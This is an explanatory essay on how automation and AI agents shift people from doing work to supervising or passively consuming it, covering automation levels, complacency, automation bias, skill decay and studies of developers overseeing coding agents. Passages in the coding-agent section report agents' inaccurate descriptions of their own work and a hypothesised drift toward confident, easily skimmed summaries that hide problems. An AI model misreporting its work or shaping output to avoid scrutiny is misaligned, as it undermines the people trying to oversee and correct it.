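# Human-AI division of labour and the risk that people become passive consumers of algorithmic output

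## What does it mean for people to move from doing work to supervising or consuming it?

Automation means that a machine carries out all or part of a task that a person used to do. It rarely replaces the person entirely. An autopilot holds an aircraft's height and heading while the pilots watch the instruments, a navigation app picks the route while the driver steers, and a chatbot drafts a letter that somebody signs. The person's part in the work changes, and so does what they practise from day to day. Psychologists and engineers began studying this issue in aviation around the middle of the twentieth century. The issue has since spread to hospitals, schools and offices, and most recently to the users of artificial intelligence (AI).

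People who stop doing a task may become worse at it and worse at noticing when the machine gets it wrong. But machines often do the task better, faster or more cheaply, which is why people adopted them.

### One report, three roles

An analyst at a city library service might have to produce a report on whether to close a branch. Her role depends on who sets the report's goal, who writes it and who checks it.

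If she is the producer, she decides which questions the report must answer, pulls the lending figures, talks to the branch staff, writes the text and checks the sums. She is still the producer if she uses a spreadsheet throughout.

As a supervisor, she gives the question and the data to an AI system and checks its draft against the figures. She notices that the draft counts renewals as new loans, and sends it back. Thomas Sheridan, an MIT engineer who spent much of his career on this role, divides it into six functions in his essay *Automation*: planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience. On that account, supervision is real work, and much of it requires the same knowledge as writing the report.

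A person who types a one-line request and forwards whatever comes back is a passive consumer. She set a goal in some sense, but so loosely that the machine's output determined nearly everything important, such as which costs to count and which alternatives to compare.

| Role | Who sets the goal? | Who makes the thing? | Who checks it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producer | The person | The person, perhaps with tools | The person |
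| Supervisor | The person | The machine | The person |
| Passive consumer | Someone else, or the person in the loosest terms | The machine | Nobody |

These roles depend on the task, so one person can hold several of them in a morning. The analyst might write the argument herself and take the population forecast on trust. Consuming is often reasonable, since nobody recomputes a weather forecast before taking an umbrella. It becomes a problem when other people rely on a check that did not happen. The city council believes that an analyst has checked the report, but it receives the same document whether she read it closely or just forwarded it. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), an article on medical training, makes the same point about trainee doctors, whose supervisors cannot tell from the outside whether they are weighing an AI system's output or just reading it.

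### How engineers have divided the work

The best-known attempt to say which tasks belong to people and which to machines came out of air traffic control. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, drew up a list of eleven abilities. They judged people better at six of them:

- detecting faint light or sound
- perceiving patterns
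- improvising
- storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part
- reasoning inductively, that is, from cases to a general principle
- exercising judgment

The machines of the day had the advantage in the other five:

- responding quickly and applying force smoothly
- repeating routine tasks
- holding information briefly and then erasing it
- reasoning deductively, which included calculation
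- doing many things at once

Engineers came to read the list as a rule for giving each function to whichever side, human or machine, performs it better. That rule has aged badly, because software now recognises faces and extracts general patterns from masses of data, so several items in the human column are at least in dispute. The psychologists had expected such changes, and wrote that they could not foresee what machines people would build. Fitts himself came to regard making such a list as a trap.

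Better machines do not remove a deeper difficulty with the rule. It treats a function as something a designer can take out of a person's job without changing the rest. A pilot who no longer steers has the new task of watching the autopilot and loses the practice that steering gave. The 1951 report is clearer about this than its reputation suggests. Fitts and colleagues wanted human roles to be active rather than passive, partly because activity helps people learn and stay proficient. They also warned that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose some skill in manual control. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge developed this worry into a general argument in 1983. A design standard from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, now requires that users have an active role, through meaningful tasks, at any level of automation.

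The phrase "level of automation" goes back to work on underwater robots. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) studied vehicles and mechanical arms that a person directs from a distance while a computer handles part of the control. At the MIT laboratory where the study was done, an operator could record the steps for unscrewing a nut, then run them all with one button. The arm turned the nut and pulled. If it met resistance, meaning the nut was still on the bolt, it turned the nut again. The operator watched and could take over at any time by pulling the control stick.

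Between moving the arm by hand and leaving everything to the computer there are many arrangements, and Sheridan and Verplank ranked ten of them. In a later, shortened form the scale runs roughly as follows:

1. The computer gives no help; the person decides and acts.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
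6. It carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time.
7. It acts, and then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person.
10. It decides and acts with no reference to the person at all.

The scale measures how much authority the designer has given the machine, not how people use the authority they keep, so choosing a low level is not enough to guarantee that they supervise it. At level 4 the person formally makes the decision, but someone who accepts every recommendation without reading it is a passive consumer. At level 7 a conscientious operator may still study each report and correct the machine's settings for next time.

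A single number also doesn't show which part of the work the machine has taken. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. For the library report, one tool might collect every lending record automatically and leave the analysis to the analyst. Another might wait for her to supply the records and then produce the analysis and the recommendation. Both tools automate part of the task, but only the first leaves her to work out what the figures mean. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge an arrangement first by its effects on human performance, because automation changes what people do and can give them new coordination work.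 Designers would then consider factors such as the machine's reliability and the harm a wrong action could do.

Economists reach a similar view by studying wages. They treat a job as a bundle of tasks, and a machine may replace the worker in a task or make the worker more productive at it. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) argued that replacement always lowers labour's share of the value produced, while the creation of new tasks suited to people raises it. In *Expertise* (2026), Autor and Thompson argue that the effect on wages depends on which tasks the machine takes. If it takes the simple ones, the remaining work demands more expertise, so fewer people qualify for it and it tends to pay better. If it takes the expert ones, more people can do the remaining work and the wage tends to fall. They make the same argument more plainly in *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026). By this reasoning, an analyst's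 wage is more likely to rise if software formats her tables than if it does the analysis and leaves her the formatting.

### An old worry

These concerns predate computers. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith described a pin workshop where ten men, each doing at most two or three of the operations, together made about 48,000 pins a day. Smith thought none of them could have made twenty working alone. Much later in the book, he warned that a worker who spends a lifetime on a few simple operations has no occasion to use his understanding, and so loses the habit of using it. His remedy was basic schooling, partly at public expense. But he did not think narrow work always dulls people. He described a boy whose job was to open and shut a valve on a steam engine, and who tied a string to it so that the engine would work the valve and he could play.

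Smith's pin-maker still made part of each pin. Harry Braverman, an American writer who had trained as a coppersmith, was concerned with who does the thinking. His *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) argues that managers systematically separate planning work from doing it. They collect craftsmen's knowledge, move it to an office, and send it back to the shop floor as instructions. One of the book's main examples is the numerically controlled machine tool. A machinist used to read the drawing, choose the cuts and guide the tool. With numerical control, a programmer specifies all this in advance on a tape, and the machinist loads the metal and watches the machine.

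Critics replied that Braverman had looked mostly at the jobs that lost skill. The same machines created work for programmers and engineers, and in some workshops the machinists learned to write the programs themselves. This weakens the claim that work as a whole is losing skill, but it is less of an answer for the machinist who now watches the machine. Braverman's planners were also human, whereas an AI system that chooses the structure of a report or the design of a program takes over part of the planning as well as the execution. The office worker may then be left watching too.

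### Skill loss that finished work conceals

When a machine takes over a task, people may lose the skill to do it, which is called deskilling, or never acquire it because the machine did the task during their training, which is called never-skilling. A radiologist who read scans for twenty years before AI arrived can suffer only deskilling in that task, while a student who has never read a scan without AI is at risk of never-skilling.

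Work done with the tool cannot reveal either of them. Suppose a proofreader finds 80 of every 100 errors working alone, and 95 with a checking program. Two years later she finds 60 alone and still 95 with the program. Her employer, who sees only the corrected pages, notices no change. If the program has improved in the meantime, the pages will even have got better while her own proofreading got worse. Measuring her unaided performance would reveal the loss.

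Deskilling and never-skilling also call for different comparisons. To detect deskilling, researchers compare a person's unaided performance now with their unaided performance before. A person who never developed the skill has no earlier level to compare, so researchers must instead find similar people who trained without the machine, which becomes harder as the tool spreads. Tsim and colleagues suspect that never-skilling is less visible than deskilling because nobody sees a decline in a skill that was never there. They mention a hospital resident, a doctor still in training, whose AI-written patient note was flawless in structure and detail, but who struggled to explain the reasoning behind it. This is only an anecdote, and Tsim and colleagues say that direct evidence of never-skilling among trainee clinicians does not yet exist.

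Lacking a skill is not always harmful. Tsim and colleagues repeat an example from other medical authors, in which surgeons who trained after keyhole surgery became widespread never learned to operate without it and do not need to. Whether a missing skill matters depends on whether anyone will need it, for instance to take over when the machine fails or to judge whether its output is right.

### The division in late 2026

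Until recently, an AI system returned one thing at a time, such as a prediction or a paragraph, and a person decided what to do with it. An AI agent uses tools to carry out a task of many steps with little human direction. As of late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. A programmer describes the change she wants, and the agent searches the code, forms a plan, edits the files, runs the tests and reports back. In the terms of Parasuraman and colleagues, one tool now automates all four stages to a high level. Depending on its settings, an agent may stop for permission before every command, which is level 5 on the ten-level scale, or work through to the end and then report, which is level 7.

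Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an AI agent is hard to supervise whether it asks for permission often or seldom. The programmer wants the job done but must also oversee it. If the agent constantly asks for permission, she gets used to granting it and stops reading closely what she approves. If it seldom asks, she faces many intermediate steps that the agent produced faster than she could review them. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that users gradually change from active participants into passive processors of information. This position paper relies on users' own reports and research into older kinds of automation, so it gives good reason to expect this change but doesn't establish how common it is.

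Research on experienced developers who oversee coding agents found that they tended to assume an agent would do what its plan said, and that code which passed its tests was correct. These are reasonable shortcuts for someone who cannot read everything, and automatic tests catch mistakes that a tired reader would miss. But tests cover only what their writer thought to test, and if the agent also wrote the tests, a developer who looks no further has not checked the work.

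## Why are people poor supervisors of machines that usually work?

A developer who relies on a passing test is in much the same position as the operator of an automated chemical plant forty years ago. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about process plants, where control-room operators keep temperatures, pressures and flows within limits. Computers had taken over much of this work, leaving the operators to monitor it. She explained why this could leave them with a harder job than the one the computers had taken over, and researchers have been testing parts of her explanation since.

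### The leftover job

Bainbridge argues that designers may see the operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to remove that person from the system. The operator is left with the tasks the designers cannot automate, an arbitrary collection that nobody put together with a person in mind. Designers' own errors can also be a major source of trouble in running the plant, although Bainbridge admitted that people who had figures on this were reluctant to publish them.

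Once a process is automated, the operator's remaining job is mostly to watch the automatic controls and take over if they fail. Taking over requires skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with few adjustments, and the output settles quickly. A novice overshoots and then corrects too far, so the output swings around the target. Because skills fade without use, operators who have only watched for years may handle the plant like novices.

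People who supervise an automated plant also lack an up-to-date picture of what it is doing. Operators who controlled a process by hand would sometimes come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has to act as soon as an alarm sounds doesn't have time to do this. A takeover also usually means that something has gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling. If a reading then jumps, the operator can't easily tell whether a fault in the plant or their own clumsy correction caused it. Bainbridge concluded that a person taking over should be more skilled and less busy than average, whereas automation tends to produce someone who is out of practice and suddenly has a great deal to do.

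Bainbridge thought people were also bad at watching, even though it seems easier. Managers had tried to keep operators attentive by making them write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the readings instead, but then somebody must notice when the alarm breaks. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so that nothing looks wrong until the controls reach their limit.

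Bainbridge called checking a computer's decisions an impossible task for the operator. The owners installed the computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person does, using more information and working faster. The operator cannot repeat its calculations in time, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. People who are not good enough at making a decision may also be unable to recognise a bad one.

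That conclusion is too strong as a general rule, because checking an answer is sometimes far easier than finding it. A traveller can confirm that a proposed route reaches the station without being able to work out the quickest one. Checking is hardest when a wrong answer looks just like a right one. Bainbridge herself allowed for differences between plants. If a process can shut down cheaply and safely, the controls can do this without anyone taking over. If alarms are frequent, operators get plenty of practice. The most reliable systems, which seldom need anyone to step in, may require the most spending on training.

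### What happens to attention

For her claim about watching, Bainbridge relied on Norman Mackworth's studies of British military personnel in the 1940s. His volunteers watched a pointer move in single steps around a clock-like dial and had to report the occasional double step. As the session went on, they missed more double steps and took longer to report the ones they saw. The decline was clear after the first half hour. Breaks, shorter sessions and feedback on their performance all helped.

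Bainbridge took this to mean that even highly motivated people can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. This overstates the finding, since people whose detection rate has dropped still catch some signals. But a plant operator's shift lasts many times longer than half an hour, and a serious fault may not occur for months.

Most supervisors have other work to do, unlike Mackworth's volunteers. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave 40 people a simulated flight on a personal computer. The volunteers did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch the malfunctions the routine missed. For some volunteers, the share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed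 the same, either high or low, through four 30-minute sessions. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, volunteers with the constant routine were much worse at noticing its failures than those whose routine kept changing. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very well with either routine. So they could see the failures, but apparently stopped looking when they had other work to do. The single-task result doesn't contradict Mackworth, because these sessions ended around the time his volunteers' decline became clear.

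Reliability alone does not explain the result, because some of the volunteers with a constant routine had one that was constantly poor, and a perfectly rational supervisor would have watched it closely. Consistent performance may make people less watchful even when that performance is poor.

### Failing to look and failing to believe

Researchers call this kind of neglect complacency. Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey compared it with a closely related problem, automation bias, in a 2010 review. Complacency is mainly a problem of monitoring, in which a person too rarely checks the machine or the raw information behind it. Automation bias affects decisions. A person follows wrong advice (an error of commission) or fails to act because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission).

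The library analyst from the branch-closure example could make either mistake. Suppose the AI system's draft has visits falling by 40%, but the door counter's log shows a fall of 4%. If she never opens the log, she may be complacent. If she reads the log but still sends the council the 40% figure because she thinks the system has probably allowed for something she hasn't, she is showing automation bias.

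Complacency and automation bias often overlap. People can look straight at a figure that contradicts the machine without taking it in, and it is then hard to tell whether they failed to check or failed to believe what they saw. Parasuraman and Manzey therefore put attention at the centre of both problems. They found both in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not cure complacency and instructions did not prevent automation bias, which suggests that a warning to double-check the output will not be enough.

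### Taking over late

After noticing a failure, the person supervising a machine has to take over. People who were only watching a task respond more slowly and less well when this happens, which is called the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied it with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to recommend or make decisions. When the expert system failed, people who had been relying on it took longer to decide what to do.

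The slower people also had lower situation awareness, which means perceiving what is going on, understanding it, and anticipating what will happen next. The amount of control a person kept made a large difference. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. People have to work out how a route's parts fit together when they choose it themselves, but they can follow each step of a program's choice without doing so. If that is right, better displays will solve only part of the problem.

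A later experiment suggests that it matters which part of the work the machine takes. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, had 30 students try to eliminate coloured boxes before they drifted to the centre of a screen. There were always too many boxes, so the students needed a strategy. Kaber and Endsley compared ten ways of dividing the work, from fully manual to fully automatic. The students eliminated the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer helped carry it out. They eliminated fewer when the computer also helped devise the strategy. However, more boxes reached the centre under fully manual control than under any other arrangement.

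A meta-analysis of 18 experiments (Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, 2014) found that as the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and, less consistently, people's workload fell. But their situation awareness tended to get worse, as did their performance when the automation failed. The harm was most likely once the machine went beyond analysing information and began to select the action. For the library analyst, this would be the step from software that charts the lending figures to software that recommends closing the branch.

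So the same design can give better results when it works and worse results when it fails. Which effect matters more depends on how often it fails and how much harm each failure does. The experiments can't determine this for any real workplace, because researchers have to stage failures often enough to measure how people respond.

### When it makes sense to stop checking

Nobody can call a supervisor complacent without some standard for how much checking is enough. A simple one compares what a check costs with the loss it can be expected to prevent. Checking pays if:

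error rate × chance of catching the error × loss from an error > cost of checking

Suppose an error that gets through costs 200, a check catches half of all errors, and each check costs 2 in the reader's time. At an error rate of 5%, a check saves 5 on average, so it is worth making. At 2% it saves exactly what it costs, and below that the reader loses by checking. For 1,000 pieces of work the figures are:

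| Error rate | Checked? | Errors caught | Errors that get through | Loss from errors | Cost of checking | Total |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | Yes | 25 | 25 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| 5% | No | 0 | 50 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 1% | Yes | 5 | 5 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| 1% | No | 0 | 10 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |

When the machine's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, a sensible reader stops checking. Ten errors now get through instead of 25, and the total cost falls from 7,000 to 2,000. But the reader, who used to catch half the errors, now catches none. Anyone who investigates one of the ten will find that a person approved it without reading it, and may blame that person even though fewer errors now get through.

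The calculation depends on inputs that supervisors often have to guess. If attention flags and a check catches only one error in five, the break-even error rate rises from 2% to 5%, so poor checking becomes a reason not to check at all. The average loss can also mislead. If one piece of work could do 20,000 worth of damage, checking it is worthwhile at any error rate above 0.02%, and the reader should pick it out if she can. She also needs to know when the error rate changes. If an update takes the machine from 1% back to 5%, a reader who has stopped checking has no direct way to find out. Occasional checks therefore help her judge whether the decision not to check is still sound, as well as catching errors.

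Now suppose the reader bears only a tenth of the loss, 20 out of every 200, and customers or the public bear the rest. She still bears the full 2 for each check, so checking is worthwhile for her only when the error rate is above 20%. At 5%, checking 1,000 pieces of work would take time worth 2,000 and save her only 500, so she leaves them unchecked. Together, she and the others are then 3,000 worse off than if she had checked.

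For any error rate between 2% and 20%, not checking is reasonable for her but wasteful for everyone together. Telling her to be more vigilant doesn't reduce the work of checking or increase her share of the loss. The library analyst may be in this position, because she would have to spend the afternoon checking the figures, while the council and the branch's users would suffer most of the harm from a bad closure.

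### Supervising coding agents

Software developers are now the most closely studied supervisors of AI agents. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All used agents at least weekly, and most had seven or more years of programming experience. Twelve worked at Microsoft, the researchers' employer.

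These developers did a good deal of supervising before the agent wrote anything. Some listed actions it must never take, such as deleting certain files. They drafted plans with it, argued over them, and divided large jobs into pieces small enough to test. But they rarely watched the agent work. Because the pieces were small, it finished quickly, and most developers waited for the result.

The developers found the agent's code harder to review than they would have expected their own to be. One spent a long time finding where to change a font size because the agent had written the program. Asking the agent for a correction could create more work, since it might alter other parts of the code and the developer then had to reread everything.

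Many trusted the agent's plan or the test results instead of reading the code. Dhanorkar and colleagues note that agents' descriptions of their own work can be wrong, and one developer estimated that this happens about one time in ten. A developer who gave the best defence of relying on tests argued that people could ignore the code entirely if they took full responsibility for the tests and made sure the written specification captured what the product manager or designer wanted. People would then be checking something shorter and easier to understand than the code, but they would still have to check it properly.

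Developers trusted the agents most when they knew least about the work. One released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line and that they "looked legit". He did check the code, but he did not know Go well enough to recognise a subtle mistake, which comes close to Bainbridge's impossible task. Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when their answers agreed. This check is much less useful if the agents tend to make the same mistakes.

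Not all of this is carelessness. One developer read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on a demonstration that nobody would depend on. That difference makes sense under the checking calculation. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to more output than anyone can read. They interviewed developers but did not count the errors the developers missed, so their evidence cannot show whether the developers checked enough.

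Catalan, Dizon and colleagues (2026) saw a similar pattern in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, when they watched software engineers work with a coding agent called Cline. All of the engineers paid close attention during planning, answering the agent's questions and reading its replies, but their engagement declined as the task went on and the output piled up. They made the easiest checks that would confirm the task was finished. They examined how the agent had done it only when an error appeared, so an error that caused no visible failure would not prompt a closer look.

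Developers know about this danger. *Hedwig* (2026), a paper on adjusting how much freedom a coding agent has, surveyed 21 experienced users. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 worried about losing their own understanding of the code. Most still did not want constant interruptions. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at important milestones, and two more wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

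The usual alternative is to ask users for permission constantly, but this brings back approval fatigue, in which users approve requests without reading them. Good evidence of it would be the share of bad requests that users approve, and how that share changes over a long session. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove it, because most of a good agent's requests should be approved.

Mitchell and colleagues also worry that if developers of AI systems treat each approval as a sign of success and train on it, a tired user's clicks could teach an agent to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Later users would then find it even harder to notice problems. Mitchell and colleagues propose this as a possible mechanism but do not measure it.

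*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a project in which agents wrote and reviewed the code, and the human operator could not feasibly read all of it. Control had to come instead from turning confirmed faults into new tests and adding lessons from earlier work to a rulebook for the agents. The case study also cites an experiment by Balepur and colleagues (2026), in which coding agents helped people complete an initial task but left them with a weaker understanding of the code. When they later had to extend the program without the agent, most of their advantage disappeared.

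## How does a skill fade when a machine takes over the task?

Bainbridge's operators lost skill because the computer had taken over control of the process. It is harder to estimate how much they would lose, and how fast, because most of the evidence comes from people who learned something in a laboratory and then stopped doing it altogether. Someone who works alongside a machine has often practised the task for years and may still do a little of it by hand.

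### Skills left unused

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 178 results from studies that trained people in a task, tested them, and tested them again after a period without practice. It expressed each loss in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's scores vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, an average performer who loses one standard deviation falls to a level that about 84% of the group had beaten right after training.

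People tested again on the same day had lost almost nothing. For gaps of more than a year, Arthur and colleagues reported a loss of 1.4 standard deviations in their summary, but their detailed results give about 1.3, based on only three data points. The loss didn't grow steadily in between. It averaged about 1.0 after gaps of one to seven days and 0.65 after one to three months, perhaps because the studies with different gaps also used different tasks. They also mistakenly wrote that after a year the average person performed at less than 92% of the earlier level. A loss of 1.4 standard deviations puts the average person below about 92% of the newly trained group, but it doesn't measure what percentage of the performance was lost.

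Skill loss differed clearly by type of task. It was 0.75 for physical tasks, which depend on things like strength and coordination, and 1.15 for cognitive tasks. Research on pilots also suggests that cognitive skills fade more. The loss was 1.00 for tasks scored on accuracy and 0.32 for those scored on speed. If the same holds within one person, somebody returning to a task after a long break may work at nearly the old pace but make more mistakes.

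Two later reviews found different patterns of skill loss. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) covers 1,344 results on skills that involve movement. Without practice, people lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. But *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which pools 111 results from research relevant to workplaces, reports an average loss of only 0.38 standard deviations and no clear linear relationship between the loss and the time without practice. Unused skills do fade, but these reviews don't provide a rate that can be applied to an experienced accountant.

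### Why relearning is faster

Someone who fails at a task when they first return to it may still have kept part of the skill. In the 1880s the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables and later measured how much less time he needed to learn them again. After a day he saved about a third of the original time, and after a month he still saved about a fifth.

The psychologists Robert and Elizabeth Bjork proposed in 1992 that disuse reduces how easily a person can recall something (its retrieval strength) but not how firmly the person has learned it (its storage strength). In their theory, practice after a long break restores access to what the person has already learned, whereas a beginner has to learn it for the first time. Armed forces rely on this when they call up reservists and expect them to need only limited refresher training.

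Quick relearning helps an accountant who has a month to prepare, but it does little for a plant operator who must act as soon as the alarm sounds. When a person is expected to take over from a failed machine, their first attempt matters most. A test made up of many attempts can hide the loss of skill, because people relearn the task while taking it.

### Handing mental work to a tool

Unlike the people described so far, who did nothing in place of the task, someone who hands part of a task to a machine may use the spare attention for something else. Psychologists call this handover cognitive offloading. In *Cognitive Offloading*, Risko and Gilbert (2016) define it as physical action that reduces the mental work a task requires, such as tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture or setting a reminder on a phone. They argue that people decide when to offload partly by judging their own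 abilities, so someone who misjudges them can offload too much or too little.

People can judge well what to hand over to a machine. In *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading* (Hu, Luo and Fleming, 2019), volunteers learned pairs of words and could save some of the pairs on a computer. They saved the hardest ones, and did better when they could look them up.

The harm from relying on a tool shows when the tool is gone. Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, ran three experiments, each with 172 people, who copied arrangements of 12 pictures from one window on a tablet to another. Only one window was visible at a time, so people could either memorise several pictures at once or keep looking back. In the first experiment, half of them had to wait two seconds each time they wanted to look back. This group looked back less and copied less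 well than the other half, but remembered the arrangements better in a surprise test afterwards.

Warning people about the test did not prevent the memory loss when they were free to choose how often to look. In the third experiment, Grinschgl and colleagues made some people offload as much as possible, and those who knew about the test almost completely made up for the loss, presumably because they used the attention they had saved to learn the pictures. These experiments measured memory for particular pictures within a single session, which is very different from losing a professional skill. They do suggest that what people do with the freed attention matters as much as the offloading itself. A library analyst who lets a spreadsheet add up the loans will not get better at adding, but she will get better at working out why loans fell at one branch if she spends the saved time on that.

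### Four explanations for one bad score

The proofreader who used to find 80 of every 100 errors working alone finds 60 after two years with a checking program. She may have lost the skill. She may be trying less hard because she is used to the program catching whatever she misses. Or she may still notice the other 20 errors but doubt herself and leave them alone. A colleague who trained with the program from the start and also finds 60 may never have been able to find more.

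A researcher could separate these causes with unaided tests on new texts of equal difficulty. In one test, the researcher would pay the proofreader well for each error she finds. In another, she would mark every word that might be wrong and say how sure she is. The researcher would also count the correct words she marks, since anyone can catch every error by marking everything. Retraining has to come last because it changes the skill. The researcher would retrain her for a few days and compare her progress with a beginner's.

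| Cause | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Lost skill | Her earlier unaided scores were higher, payment does not restore them, and she relearns faster than a beginner |
| Lower effort | Her score recovers as soon as she is paid for it |
| Lost confidence | She marks the missing errors when she has to, but says she is unsure of them |
| Skill never acquired | She has no record of higher scores and improves at a beginner's pace |

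The causes can also occur together, and ruling out ageing or a change in the work would require a comparison group that kept working without the program. Tsim and colleagues describe a further possibility, mis-skilling, in which a trainee learns something wrong and mistakes it for competence. The proofreader would then keep making the same mistakes, sure that they were correct.

People's confidence in a skill can't replace a test of that skill. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed AI users through three survey rounds and reported that confidence in checking answers to difficult problems fell from 85.7% to 68.1%. The paper attributes the drop to skill erosion, but people might equally have learned how hard the answers are to check. People can also be overconfident. Tsim and colleagues cite a study in which at least 95% of 157 first-year medical students overestimated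 their own performance with simulated patients.

### A model with invented numbers

Since most automation leaves people some of the work, it helps to have a model of partial practice. Let S be a person's skill, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and let u be the share of the work the person does by hand. Skill then changes at the rate:

a·u·(1 − S) − d·(1 − u)·S

The first part is learning, which slows as the person approaches full skill. The second is forgetting, which grows with the share of work the machine does and with the amount of skill there is to lose. The two balance when S reaches:

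a·u / (a·u + d·(1 − u))

Suppose that a is 0.6 and d is 0.2 a year. These numbers are invented and describe no real job. Skill then settles at 0.75 if the person does half the work by hand, and at 0.25 if the person does a tenth. It takes years to get there:

| Time | Expert, a tenth by hand | Beginner, a tenth by hand | Beginner, everything by hand |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 months | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
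| 1 year | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 5 years | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| 10 years | 0.32 | 0.23 | 1.00 |

A three-month study of the expert would probably find no loss, because the drop by then is only 0.04, although more than half the skill will be gone in five years. Never-skilling shows up sooner. After one year the two beginners are 0.40 apart, while the expert has lost only 0.16. So a short study that finds no deskilling is weak evidence against a slow decline, though it isn't evidence for one either.

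The model's results depend on its rates. Without practice, skill in this model takes about three and a half years to halve, compared with 6.5 months in the 2025 review. Experts may well forget more slowly than people who have just finished a training course, but it is unclear how much more slowly. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) fits a similar model to four fields, with rates of loss that differ about 25-fold. Each rate was chosen to reproduce a decline already observed, so the good fit is not independent support for the model.

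The model also treats an expert whose skill has fallen to 0.48 the same as a beginner who has reached 0.48, even though the expert would probably improve faster because they are relearning.

### When people practise less because they are worse

In real work, people often choose u, the share they do by hand. Suppose a person does half the work by hand while their skill, S, is above 0.5, but only a tenth once it drops below, because working by hand has become slow and embarrassing. An expert with this habit has a skill level that settles at 0.75. If an employer then insists for three years that the machine do nine tenths of the work, the expert's skill falls to 0.49. When the employer lifts the rule, the expert no longer wants to do more by hand, so their skill keeps falling to 0.25.

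Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, develops this idea into a full model. His equation for competence has the same form as the one above, and in a second equation reliance on the tool grows when the tool is available and competence is low. Over a range of conditions, the model has two stable states, one competent and one dependent. Two people with the same tool can end up in different states depending on what they had learned before they got it. Making the tool slightly less available does not return a dependent person to competence. Krakauer also sets a lower maximum skill for tools whose workings the user cannot reconstruct, so in his model people can gain lasting knowledge from using a map but little from using satellite navigation. He grants that the evidence for two stable states is indirect, and suggests testing for them by raising and then lowering the same people's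 access to a tool. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) contains a similar loop, in which people's reliance depends on how well the AI performs compared with them.

Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) model intelligence as a whole in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*. They track two broad abilities, reasoning in unfamiliar situations and accumulated knowledge, each of which helps to sustain the other. The capability of AI systems can strengthen or weaken these links, so both abilities may rise, whereas in the simple model above a machine can only reduce practice. Their equations also leave out u, the amount a person practises, and AI acts directly on the links.

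The more important difference is that the simple model always settles at one level for a given u and recovers if u goes back up, whereas one version of the coevolution model loses its stable level altogether when reasoning contributes less to knowledge. But Jolakoski and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration, and they call irreversible decline caused by AI a hypothesis. They show mathematically that such a collapse follows from certain assumptions, but nobody has followed AI users for long enough to measure whether people satisfy them.

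### The accountants who lost their software

Organisations seldom switch off a system that works, so a Finnish IT services company that did is a useful case. In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) studied what happened there after managers dropped a program the accountants had used for over a decade. The program handled fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, whose cost a company spreads over several years. Finnish rules allow the yearly amounts in the accounts to differ from those in the tax return, and the gap can grow if nobody reconciles them. The program calculated both amounts and filled in the tax forms.

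The program was so reliable that the accountants stopped thinking about what it did. They rarely opened its built-in explanations, and they got little from seminars on changes in tax law because they knew the program would incorporate the changes. When the company moved to a general accounting system in 2015, they couldn't say which features the new system would need. The company left out one function as a luxury, and the accountants didn't realize it was essential until the balance sheet no longer added up.

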